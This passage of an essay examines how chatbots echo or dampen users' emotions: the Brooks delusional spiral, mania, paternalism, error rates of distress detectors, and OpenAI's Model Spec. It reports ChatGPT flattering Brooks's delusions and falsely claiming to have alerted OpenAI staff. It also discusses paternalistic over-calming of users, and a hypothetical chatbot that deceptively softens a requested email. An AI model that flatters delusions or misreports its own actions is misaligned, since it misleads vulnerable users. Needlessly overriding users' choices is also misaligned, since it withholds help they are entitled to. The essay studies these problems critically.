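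| He considered inventions such as a tractor beam | Encouraged him to build them | "I don't know of any physics that would make this work." |
| He asked more than 50 times whether it was all real | Reassured him each time | "I've been agreeing with you for days, so don't rely on me. Show it to a mathematician." |
| He considered supposed signals from his future self | Presented them as evidence that he couldn't die | "They aren't evidence of that. You can die, and I'm worried about you. Who is with you?" |
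| He realized what had happened and wanted to report it | Falsely claimed to have alerted OpenAI's staff | "I can't send reports. You'll need to contact OpenAI yourself." |

The first reply is friendly and would have done Brooks no harm. By the fifth, he had spent weeks on the theory and would have found a factual answer much harder to accept. The timing matters more than the tone, because a chatbot that starts by calling an idea a breakthrough has to contradict itself to correct the user later.

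Brooks was sensible to ask for reality checks, but he asked the same chatbot in the same conversation, where self-consistency made another yes likely. When he eventually asked Google's Gemini, it told him that the scenario was almost certainly not real. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) explains that Gemini received the whole story in one message instead of helping to build it piece by piece. This is some evidence that a cooler reply could have worked earlier, although by the time Brooks asked Gemini, he was already doubtful enough to want a second opinion.

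OpenAI also had safety tools that, according to Adler, repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks wrote to the support team about the harm, its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

### When excitement is a symptom

Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and unusually high energy, most often as part of bipolar disorder. People who are manic may talk quickly, jump between ideas, spend recklessly and believe that they have special powers or a special mission. They also need much less sleep. They may hardly sleep for days and still feel wonderful, while someone kept awake for a night by excitement about a new job may be exhausted the next day.

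Mania can feel so good that a person may see no reason to seek help and may give top ratings to a chatbot that joins in. Losing sleep can also trigger or worsen mania in people prone to it. A chatbot that keeps developing someone's theory at four in the morning could therefore do harm even if everything it says about the theory is true.

A grand belief alone doesn't show that someone is manic, and a chatbot can't diagnose anyone from text. But it can notice when a user who wrote short, ordinary messages last week has been writing almost continuously for two days. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said the company was working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. Mood shifts seem the better signal, since some people always talk about their plans in grand terms.

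### Warmth for the person, accuracy about the idea

To tell enthusiasm for a person from an inflated estimate of their idea, we can compare a chatbot's replies to two messages that make the same claim with the same evidence. An elated user wrote one, and a stranger with nothing at stake wrote the other. The replies can differ in warmth, but they should give the same estimate of whether the idea is true, new, important or likely to succeed. In terms of reply gain, the chatbot's warmth can match the user's excitement, but its estimate of the idea should have a gain of zero.

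**A new job.** A user who has just been offered a job writes, "I GOT IT! They called an hour ago!" The user has little to overestimate, so the chatbot can be delighted, ask what the caller said and mention the months of applications if the user has described them. It has no reason to bring up drawbacks such as the commute. But it shouldn't say "You'll be running the place in five years", because the user has said nothing that would lead a neutral stranger to expect that. If the employer wants a £300 training fee before the first day, the chatbot should point out that this is a common sign of a scam, however happy the user is.

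Another user wants to resign tomorrow and put £40,000 of savings into a bakery. The chatbot can share the user's pleasure in baking and still do the sums. If rent is £3,000 a month and each loaf brings in £1.50 after ingredients, the bakery has to sell 2,000 loaves a month to cover the rent. A good reply might be, "I'd love to see this work. At these prices you'd need to sell about 80 loaves a day just to cover rent and ingredients. Could you run a market stall for a month before you resign?" The user may have a good answer, such as a café that has already ordered 60 loaves a day.

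**A discovery after three sleepless nights.** A third user writes, "I haven't slept since Sunday and I don't need to. I've found a formula that breaks all encryption. I have to warn the government before morning." The chatbot might reply, "You've put everything into this for three days. I haven't seen anything that shows the formula works. If it does, it should be able to break a small test key, and that test can wait until Friday. I'm more worried about your sleep. Going three nights without it and not feeling tired can be a sign of mania, so please speak to a doctor today. Is anyone with you?" The chatbot should also stop helping to develop the theory that night.

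The test also protects the user from having a sound idea dismissed because of their state. Sleeplessness is a reason to worry about the user and to put off big decisions, but it doesn't make a correct proof wrong. If the user supplies a proof, the chatbot should judge it as it would judge anyone's.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good effect. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, the interviewers made remarks about the person rather than the event, such as "I'm really happy for you", and the students still came to value the event more. A user who gets a warm reply and no estimate may well assume the estimate is favourable. When an idea is uncertain and a lot depends on it, the chatbot should therefore state its estimate outright, and repeat it if the user's claims grow.

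### What if the idea is right?

Many sensible projects look grandiose at first. People who plan to start an airline or solve a famous problem sound much the same whether they later succeed or fail. Excitement can also improve their odds by keeping them working through the dull parts. A chatbot that treated ambition as a symptom would insult many capable people and might talk some of them out of good work.

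This objection is stronger now than when Brooks was talking to ChatGPT. AI systems can do original mathematics, so an amateur using one may have found something new. A lack of credentials is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than it used to be, and is no longer enough to dismiss it.

But the same systems make it easier to produce pages of convincing nonsense, so a polished argument is weaker evidence for a claim too. Both changes are good reasons to rely less on how an idea sounds and more on checking it. A program can test a formula against known cases, and proof-checking software can verify a proof written in a suitable form. The check has to come from outside the conversation that produced the idea, because asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute, as Brooks found.

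Some ideas can't be checked quickly. Nobody can prove in an evening that a bakery will succeed, and its chances depend partly on how hard the owner works. The chatbot can say so and suggest a small trial, so the user can be ambitious without risking everything on the first attempt.

Checking takes time, and occasionally somebody else might publish first, but a real discoverer usually loses little by sleeping on the idea and testing whether it works. If Brooks had really found a flaw in internet security, the people he warned would have needed a demonstration before they could fix it.

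## When calming someone down is paternalism

When a chatbot asks a sleepless user to wait until Friday before warning the government, it slows that person down for their own good. Few people would object if the user may be manic. But most people who write to a chatbot in a heated state are not ill, and many have good reason to be upset. A developer who wants a chatbot to calm users by default needs to justify calming these people too.

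### The argument for calming by default

The argument has four premises:

1. Strong feelings can impair judgement.
2. A chatbot's replies affect how strongly users feel.
3. The chatbot can tell when a strong feeling is impairing someone's judgement.
4. Making the feeling less intense would then serve that person.

If all four are true, the chatbot should lower the intensity whenever it notices the problem.

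People certainly resign, make threats and spend money when emotional and later regret it. But feelings also inform judgement, as Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) point out in *Computer says "No"*. If a boss refuses someone a promotion because of their gender, a colleague's anger is both a recognition of the injustice and a motive to complain to HR, whereas a calmer colleague might do nothing.

Curry and Cercas Curry also describe several ways an emotion can go wrong. It may not fit the facts, like fear when there is no danger. It may rest on bad reasons, like a fear of tsunamis based on the belief that they cause genetic mutations. It may be imprudent, like showing anger to someone with a gun, or morally objectionable, like enjoying another person's pain. Calming is the obvious remedy only for imprudence. The person who fears tsunamis needs to be told that they don't cause mutations, and would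 still have good reason to fear them afterwards. Pleasant emotions can go wrong in the same ways, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's excellent maths results but the nephew cheated. A chatbot that soothed only unpleasant emotions would miss such cases.

The experiments on warmth and validation are evidence that replies affect feelings. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites another study, in which a polite chatbot provoked the least anger and a direct one provoked negative reactions. But a better conversation may not change what people do next. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 893 Reddit users who had recently posted insults, threats or other toxic comments. Some talked to a chatbot meant to reform them, and a control group did not. About a fifth of those who talked to it reflected on their behaviour, and some expressed remorse.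 Over the next month, however, they posted toxic comments about as often as the control group. The chatbots ran on models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might do better.

The weakest premise is that a chatbot can tell what is happening. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-detection systems on 875 tweets, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English. Only Black annotators fluent in the dialect judged which emotions those tweets expressed. SpanEmo, a popular system, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in more standard English and 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often with the dialect as with more standard English. Swearing influenced the systems more than it influenced the Black annotators.

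The tweets were more than a decade old and lacked context, so a current model that can read a whole conversation should do better. But the premise requires more than detecting anger. Two users might write the same furious sentence, one after weeks of checking the facts and the other after misreading a text message. Only the second user's judgement is in doubt, and the sentence alone doesn't show which user wrote it.

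Whether less emotional intensity would help someone also depends on who they are. Curry and Cercas Curry observe that a friend may encourage your anger if you find it hard to stand up for yourself, but try to deflate your pride if you tend to be arrogant. A chatbot often has too little information about the user to make that choice. Developers also have little evidence about the effects of choosing wrongly. According to *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026), earlier research on emotional-support systems did not evaluate whether the systems became overprotective or encouraged passivity over repeated conversations.

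### Does a change of tone count?

Some users objected to GPT-5.2 Instant's calming phrases as patronizing, but philosophers usually define paternalism more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only because the person acting believes it will do them good.

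Users rarely consent to a change of tone they didn't ask for. The company's motive is less clear, because it may want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity as well as help the user. But the main question is whether a tone can interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. Suppose the furious employee asks a chatbot at 11 p.m. to write an email telling the whole department that her manager is a thief.

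| What the chatbot does | Does it interfere? |
|---|---|
| Writes the email and keeps its own remarks calm | No. She gets what she asked for. |
| Writes the email and warns that it could cost her job | No. She has another fact to consider. |
| Openly refuses to write it before morning, for her own good | Arguably. She can still write it herself, but the refusal is meant to change her choice. |
| Writes a milder email and says it is as strong as she wanted | Yes. It deceives her about what she is sending. |

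By this definition, a calm tone alone is not paternalism. It is closer to a nudge, which influences people's choices without removing options or making them much more burdensome. Dworkin considers even a printed health warning too weak to interfere with a smoker's liberty.

Nudges can still be objectionable if people don't notice them. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it on finding out and it would then stop working. A tone chosen to make the employee drop a justified complaint could well fail this test. The chatbot can avoid the problem by saying openly what it is doing, for example, "I'd like to slow down here, because you can't unsend this." Openness may do little to weaken the nudge. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew it was there to influence them.

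False reassurance is worse than a calm tone. Dworkin gives the example of a doctor who tries to protect a dying patient's mood by saying the disease isn't fatal. The doctor may not be trying to change any decision, but the lie still misuses the patient's trust. A chatbot that told the employee "I'm sure she didn't mean it" would do something similar, because it doesn't know what the manager meant.

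A reply can also be insulting without being paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. "Take a breath" leaves every option open, but it implies that the user can't manage their own feelings.

### How much interference the user's state can justify

A reply that interferes may still be justified. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge who doesn't understand the warnings. Soft paternalism allows us to stop them long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, but if they do and still want to cross, we have to let them. Hard paternalism sometimes allows us to stop them anyway. Arneson (1998) states the soft view more generally in *Paternalism*, writing that interference can be justified only if the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

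A chatbot following the soft view could ask the employee whether she realizes that the department's mailing list includes the chief executive. If she does, it should help her or give a reason other than her own good for declining. Her anger doesn't make her choice involuntary. If it did, few strikes or divorces would be voluntary. The choices of someone who has gone three nights without sleep and feels no need for it are much more likely to be involuntary.

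Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with a person's mistaken means to her ends, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. If the employee wants credit for her work and to keep her job, the chatbot can point out that the email may lose her both. If she has decided that telling the truth publicly is worth losing the job, the chatbot could stop her only by overriding her values, which needs a much stronger justification.

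### Anger that is right but unhelpful

The argument for calming is based only on what a feeling does to the person who has it. Srinivasan (2018) argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that this is incomplete. Her main example is a 1965 debate in Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Baldwin described what white Americans had done to Black Americans. Buckley did not dispute the history, but asked what good it would do to dwell on it and warned that Black anger would meet white violence.

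Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger often makes things worse for the angry person, but she says it can still be apt, meaning that it fits what has happened. If an unfaithful partner tells you not to be angry because it will only make them cheat more, they may be right about the effect. But they have ignored your reason for being angry, and saying this gives you another reason to be angry with them.

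Anger is apt only if someone has done something morally wrong, not merely disappointing. The angry person must also know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying dinner would not be apt. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty. A person who recognized every injustice and always acted correctly, but felt nothing, would be missing something valuable.

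People who suffer injustice may have to choose between feeling the anger it deserves and improving their situation. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a second wrong on top of the original one. It is worst for people already stereotyped as shrill or violent, because their anger is more likely to count against them.

Some philosophers reject this defence of anger. Srinivasan discusses Martha Nussbaum's view that anger involves a wish to make the offender suffer, and replies that an angry friend may only want the offender to recognize the hurt. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, grants that there is normally good reason to judge wrongs accurately, but argues that we should still give up anger. Srinivasan's argument shows that calming someone can involve a loss even when it leaves them better off in other ways, though she does not claim that aptness always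 outweighs the consequences. Anyone who thinks that feelings matter only for their effects will deny that this loss exists.

Calming a user can resemble tone policing, which means criticizing how someone complains instead of answering the complaint. Srinivasan describes how bigots explain away a woman's anger by calling her shrill, as if it came from her character and not from any good reason. In a lecture announced in the University of York's *Affective injustice from anger gaslighting to grief gaslighting*, the philosopher Shiloh Whitney uses "anger gaslighting" to mean making someone doubt herself about her anger. *Affective injustice, sanism and psychiatry* (2024) is about the harm done to people seen as mentally ill when others treat their emotions as signs of a disorder. A chatbot with memory could easily do this. If a user mentions having bipolar disorder in March and complains in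 June that the landlord hasn't fixed the boiler, the chatbot might ask about sleep and ignore the boiler, treating the complaint as a symptom.

Telling people to calm down also gives them work to do. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills examine the usual ways of managing anger and argue that each makes victims of oppression either turn away from the wrong or harm themselves. Someone who avoids racist colleagues will feel less anger, but will also have less say at work. Someone who stops listening to sexist jokes will know less about what is going on. Archer and Mills do not object to people doing these things for their own sake. If a user writes, "I need one evening without thinking about this", a chatbot can reasonably suggest a film.

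### A user who describes real mistreatment

Suppose a warehouse worker's supervisor has been making racist jokes about her in front of the team for months. HR closed her complaint without interviewing anyone. She asks a chatbot to help her write to the regional director, and she wants the letter to call the supervisor a racist and the HR staff cowards.

The chatbot could tell her to let go of her anger because the director will take a calmer letter more seriously. This may be true, but the advice makes her responsible for other people's prejudice. If the chatbot encouraged her to stay furious, she might lose the job. Srinivasan thinks "don't get angry" and "nurse your anger" are each only partly right. She imagines that the parent of a Black girl who is regularly sexually harassed at school would want to give her both pieces of advice.

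A chatbot can at least avoid presenting practical advice as a judgement on the feeling. It might write, "If he's been making those jokes for months, you have every right to be angry, and HR should have spoken to the people who heard them. The director might unfairly use the word 'cowards' as an excuse to ignore the rest. Do you want to keep the word?" She can then decide whether the word is worth that risk. *Emotional Injustice* (2024) interprets Srinivasan as recommending a similar approach, making apt emotions productive instead of concealing them.

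Reconciliation can be poor advice too. In *Swallowing Traumatic Anger*, Mills (2019) argues that pressure to forgive can harm victims of family abuse. Those who apply it often confuse forgiving someone with resuming the relationship, and some want to avoid an uncomfortable estrangement. A chatbot that tried to repair every family quarrel would add to that pressure.

The "if" in the reply to the warehouse worker matters because the chatbot has heard only her account. Srinivasan thinks anger at a wrong that never happened is not apt, though it is excusable if the person had good grounds for believing in the wrong. The factory worker's anger at the mayor is therefore apt only if there was a bribe. When a chatbot doesn't know whether a grievance is true, it has no basis for telling the user to be more or less angry, but it can help them find out.

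### Seventy-five false alarms for every real case

The case for intervening is strongest in an emergency, but emergencies are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI says its initial estimates may change materially.

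Suppose a detector for psychosis and mania flags 95% of the people who have either condition (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of those who have neither (its specificity). These rates are assumptions and don't come from OpenAI. If every possible case in OpenAI's estimate is real, 700 out of a million users are ill. The detector would flag 665 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 999,300, which is 49,965 people, or about 75 for each correct flag.

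Intervening in 665 real cases and 49,965 false alarms does more good than harm only if the average benefit in a real case is more than about 75 times the average harm of a false alarm.

A milder response can pass this test where a drastic one fails. Suppose that refusing to continue until the user sees a doctor does 500 units of good in a real case and 10 units of harm in a false alarm. That ratio of 50 is too low to make up for the false alarms, so the refusal does more harm than good overall. Asking "How have you been sleeping?" might do only 100 units of good but 1 unit of harm, and that ratio of 100 is high enough to pass. For suicide, the same detector would produce about 35 false alarms for each correct flag. If a plain question has even a small chance of preventing a death, asking it is easily worth 35 awkward moments.

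Better information helps even more. The table shows several ways of improving on the first detector.

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of a million users | 665 | 49,965 | 75 |
| The same, plus a second check that confirms 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones | 599 | 4,997 | 8 |
| One check of a million users with 99.9% specificity | 665 | 999 | 1.5 |
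| One check of 1,000 users, of whom 100 are ill | 95 | 45 | 0.5 |

The second check could be the question about sleep. There would then be only eight false alarms for each correct flag, so even the drastic response would pass, but the two checks together would miss about 100 of the 700 people who need help. The last row represents users like the one with the encryption formula. It assumes that one in ten people who report three sleepless nights and an urgent discovery is manic. The evidence in the conversation has already ruled out nearly everyone else.

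Real detectors may be much better than the first row suggests. A detector with 95% specificity would flag about 5% of all users, so OpenAI must have used a more specific method or corrected for false flags to reach its estimate of 0.07%. But the company acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms also won't be spread evenly. If a distress detector had the same disparity that Dorn and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini's readings of anger, users who write in African American Vernacular English would face a false-alarm rate of 14% instead of 5%, or about 210 false flags for each correct one. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 5% of healthy users each week, 93% of them would receive at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because of how they write.

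OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but gives no figure for how often untroubled users received a calming reply. In its example of the behaviour it wants, a terrified user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help stopping it. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests naming five visible objects and breathing slowly, and recommends talking to someone. This isn't paternalism, because the user asked for help, but the same reply would be absurd if the user were a novelist testing a character's dialogue. Even in serious cases the right reply can be unclear, since clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether they were desirable.

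### Why leaving users alone is not simple either

Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that conversational AI should not regulate emotions, except in cases such as psychotherapy. But a chatbot that doesn't try to regulate users' feelings still influences them. Defenders of nudging make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use causes harm, because they can monitor use and keep some control over chatbots after release. So a company is still making a choice when it lets its chatbot match every user's anger.

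This shows that developers have to choose a default, but they need a separate reason to make it calm, just as a cafeteria manager who has to put some food at eye level needs a reason to choose salad.

A second reply is that amplification can also interfere with autonomy. Pillay (2026) reported in *TIME* that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to it at least monthly for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters, and that the companies' financial incentives may conflict with users' well-being. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that people use other perspectives to test their emotional responses against reality, and that a chatbot that always validates them disrupts this. They suggest that over months, a person's feelings may come to reflect the system's influence more than the person's own history and values, which they call affective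 self-alienation.

If a company has been stoking users' anger to keep them talking, it can stop without their permission, and stopping is not paternalism. Pushing users towards calm would need a further argument. Ifländer and colleagues say that altered feelings may seem authentic to the person who has them, which makes self-alienation hard to test for. They count an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognizes it as harm. That may sometimes be right, but it lets an outsider overrule what users say about their own feelings, which is what critics of paternalism fear. A chatbot trained to calm people could also cause self-alienation.

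People may also be glad, once they are calm, that someone slowed them down. Dworkin describes a view on which paternalism is justified if we would all agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, we might all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide because we know that anyone can become depressed. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging people's choices by a standard within their own point of view, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by a standard wholly outside it. If the employee herself thinks that she writes foolish emails at night, reminding her to wait judges her choice by her own standard.

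People's later approval of being calmed down can be misleading. Someone talked out of justified anger may approve because the persuasion worked, and people don't always judge better when they are calm. Someone whose relative pressures them into forgiving an abuser may feel relieved that week but wish years later that they had stayed angry. Later approval is better evidence if the person knows the relevant facts and how the chatbot influenced them, and if researchers also ask people the chatbot didn't try to calm whether they wish it had.

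### Asking users in advance

An AI has to guess less about when to step in if the user has given it permission in advance. A user with bipolar disorder might write while well, "If I've been writing all night, tell me to stop, and don't help me spend money." Following that instruction respects the user's judgement, because they gave it themselves and named a specific danger. Behavioural economists use a similar idea in the Save More Tomorrow programme, in which employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension.

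The instruction is hard to apply when the same user, at four in the morning, orders the chatbot to forget it. Obeying at once would make the instruction useless, but never letting the user cancel it would mean that a choice made last month always overrides what they want now. A reasonable compromise would be for cancellation to take effect after a delay that the user also chose in advance, such as 24 hours. Few people will write such instructions, though, and those who have never had a manic episode won't know that they need them.

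Settings for warmth or directness reach more people but are a weaker form of consent. People tend to leave defaults alone, which is why employees are much more likely to save for retirement when they are enrolled automatically and can opt out than when they have to opt in. So a user who has never opened the settings menu has not agreed to a calming chatbot. A user might also select "always take my side" while angry. That choice can reasonably affect the chatbot's tone, but it doesn't oblige the chatbot to say that the user's manager is plotting against them. Huang and colleagues found that the benefits of using chatbots for self-regulation depended on users' ability to set and keep boundaries. That ability may be weakest when users are upset.

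For ordinary distress, the simplest way for a chatbot to get consent is to ask, for example, "Do you want to work on the letter now, or talk about what happened first?" Answering takes a few seconds for a user who didn't need calming, and someone in real trouble may choose to talk. But asking every time would soon be as tiresome as telling everyone to breathe. The chatbot should ask only when the answer would change its reply, and should remember a preference the user has stated clearly.

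Teenagers need somewhat different treatment. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult has to justify it, while with children the burden of proof falls on those who object. A chatbot may therefore have good reason to urge a 14-year-old not to meet an online boyfriend alone, and to keep trying if the teenager rejects the advice. With an adult, it could explain the danger once and then help plan a safer meeting.

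Being young doesn't make anger less apt, however. The girl in Srinivasan's example has as much reason to be angry at her harassers as an adult would. A chatbot can press her harder than it would press an adult to tell someone who can protect her, but it shouldn't suggest that she is overreacting. If it has to guess age from the way people write, it will also sometimes treat an adult as a child, and telling an angry adult to find a trusted grown-up is unlikely to calm them.

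## Writing the behaviour into a specification

A developer has to decide how a chatbot should respond before knowing who will write to it. "Be sensitive to the user's state" is too vague to train a model on or test it against, so the developer needs something closer to a rule. This section compares six candidates and uses four user messages to show a weakness in each.

### Six rules and four messages

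The first message comes from someone whose father has just died, and the second from the tenant with the dated photographs. The third is a series of three messages that a frightened user sends over one evening. The fourth is a joke. The scores out of 10 are invented, but a simple detector might produce similar ones.

| Message | Intensity | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Grief: "My dad died this morning. I keep picking up the phone to ring him." | 9 | No doubtful claim |
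| Anger: "He's kept my WHOLE deposit for damage that's in my move-in photos. I'm livid." | 8 | 9 |
| Fear: "There's a van outside." "Two vans now. They're taking turns." "They know I've noticed. I'm not sleeping tonight." | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Joke: "MY CAT HAS DROWNED ANOTHER LAPTOP. I'M MOVING OUT. HE CAN HAVE THE FLAT." | 9 | 8, taken literally |

The next table shows how each rule does.

| Rule | Grief | Anger | Fear | Joke |
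|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | Works at first | Works | Feeds the fear | Works |
| Always reply slightly cooler | Can seem distant | Can seem doubtful | Brakes too weakly | Falls flat |
| Damp above 7 out of 10 | Calms someone who needs company | Treats a fair complaint as a problem | Never triggers | Treats a joke as a crisis |
| Damp when intensity or conviction rises | May cut the story short | May penalize new evidence | Triggers at the second message | Triggers if the joke builds |
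| Limit endorsement but not warmth | Works | Works if evidence counts | Doesn't feed the belief, but ignores the lost sleep | Works if the chatbot gets the joke |
| Let the user choose | The user has probably never chosen | The user may choose an ally | The user may choose a believer | Works |

Replying slightly cooler than the user can still let the emotion intensify. In the minimal model, the chatbot with a self-consistency of 0.5 had to keep its reply gain below 0.75 to prevent this. At a gain of 0.8, intensity would grow by about 1.5% per exchange. A cool reply can also endorse the user's belief, as in "Two vehicles taking turns would suggest some planning."

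Under the threshold rule, the assistant calms the three people who don't need it but not the one who does. A better detector would recognize the joke, but the assistant would still try to calm the bereaved user, who really is at 9, which is a normal response to a death.

Watching for a rise lets the AI catch the fear early. But people's language often becomes more negative in the middle of a counselling session that helps them, so the rule could lead the AI to interrupt a bereaved user who has just begun to describe the hospital. The AI could also misjudge the tenant, who has good reason to become more certain if a previous tenant writes to say that the landlord kept her deposit too. The rule would work better if it applied only when conviction rises without new evidence. Even then, it would not cover a user who pastes a complete theory into a new chat, because a single message has no trend.

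Limiting endorsement is the best of the six, but it can be applied too literally. A chatbot that never agreed with anyone would refuse to tell the tenant that the photographs support him, and might treat the cat owner's remark about the animal's plans as a claim it can't confirm. It could also avoid agreeing that the frightened user is under surveillance and still talk sympathetically about the vans all night.

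Letting users choose works for stable preferences, such as liking jokes in capitals, but works badly for the person watching the vans, who would probably choose to be believed.

A workable rule combines several of these. The chatbot can match the user's feeling in words but should agree with a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. If the user grows more convinced without new evidence, the chatbot should state its doubts and ask about sleep and safety. The user's preferences can change the chatbot's tone but not its factual claims. The reply to the third message about the vans might be, "It sounds frightening to sit there watching them. Two parked vans aren't a sign that anyone is watching you. Has someone threatened or followed you before? If not, I'd ring a friend now and try to sleep."

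The question about threats matters because some people who feel followed are right. If a woman says a van is following her and mentions that her violent ex-partner drives one, she has given evidence that changes the answer. The combined rule still requires the chatbot to distinguish new evidence from a repeated claim, which is harder than detecting emphasis such as capital letters.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

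OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, comes closest to limiting endorsement without limiting warmth. Under the October 27, 2025 version, the assistant should affirm the user's emotional experience "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. It should also try to recognize signs of delusion or mania.

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. Neither users nor the companies that build on its models can override a "root" rule. Either can override a "user" rule by asking explicitly, and context alone can override a "guideline". The rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania is a root rule, so a user can't override it by selecting "always believe me".

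Sample replies show how OpenAI wants the model to apply the rule. One user writes that newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress. The approved reply is curious and asks whether there were times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. Another user with the same belief is getting stressed and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. For this user, OpenAI marks the curious reply as flawed because it misses the distress. The approved reply sympathizes, describes the experience as a possible symptom of stress and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

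Neither approved reply denies the belief. The second includes the sentence "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out", which a frightened reader could take to mean that the newscasters are singling them out for unknown reasons. A root rule against affirming delusions evidently does not prevent ambiguous sentences, even in examples OpenAI chose to illustrate it.

The approved reply is firmer in the example of mania. A user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, to "connect the final dots". The reply acknowledges the user's energy but offers no flights, and suggests resting and talking to a professional or a loved one.

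On self-harm, the rule covers indirect signs as well as explicit ones. If someone writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the model should respond to the danger and not recommend a hardware store. Yet the approved reply only offers help "if" the user feels they might harm themselves, and leaves out the direct question about suicide that a crisis worker would ask. OpenAI's approved reply to "I want to shoot someone" is similarly vague, suggesting support for feeling angry or overwhelmed without telling the user not to do it.

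### Different emotions, different gains

OpenAI wants the model to echo users' emotions more strongly in some situations than in others. When a user says they got into law school, the approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!", and OpenAI praises it for matching the user's excitement. The rejected reply points out that law school is a lot of work. When a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, the model should sympathize without taking sides against the parents. The rejected replies include a lecture and a suggestion to sneak out of the window.

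The assistant should mirror romantic feelings much less strongly. If a user confesses to falling for it, it may respond kindly but should not declare a special connection in return. This follows from another root rule, on respecting real-world ties, which forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The assistant also may not initiate flirting or greater intimacy. With a lonely user, it can offer to talk but shouldn't say it wishes it were there to hold them.

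These distinctions make sense, because law school has no feelings to return and the user's joy in it doesn't take anyone's place. They also show why a single number for gain would make a poor specification.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a related distinction between tone and facts. It lets context alone change the tone, but requires an explicit instruction to change truthfulness or objectivity, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". So a user who writes in capitals may get capitals back, but shouldn't get a different answer about the vans.

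One part of the 2025 text conflicts with crisis-line practice. Under its rules, the assistant should avoid "trying to wrap things up" unless the user has signalled the end, and should never change the subject or quit in conversations about mental health. This protects a suicidal user from a chatbot that backs away, but it also seems to rule out gently closing a conversation in which the user has repeated the same grievance four times. OpenAI put reminders to take a break in the product instead of the specification, based on session length rather than what the user is saying.

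The ranking of the rules may also encourage over-damping. The instruction not to patronize users is only a guideline, while the instruction on delusions and mania is a root rule. When a model can't tell whether an excited user is manic, the rule calling for caution outranks the one calling for respect. That is reasonable in an emergency, but OpenAI's estimates imply that most excited users are not in one.

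### Teenagers and the 2026 revision

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted support, to treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and to be transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If there is imminent danger, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services.

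None of this is an instruction to make teenagers' feelings less intense. The principles will also apply to some adults, because OpenAI planned to use the teenage version whenever its age-prediction system could not confidently estimate a user's age. Adults could then verify their age.

A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026, organizing the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to interpret what someone wants. This could help it notice that a user has mentioned the vans every night this week, but it could also lead it to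 treat a complaint about a boiler as a symptom.

OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that more capable models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same criticism applies to the older example about newscasters. Almost anyone can see that a chatbot shouldn't tell the user about hidden microphones, but it is much harder to say how long the chatbot should stay curious before disagreeing.

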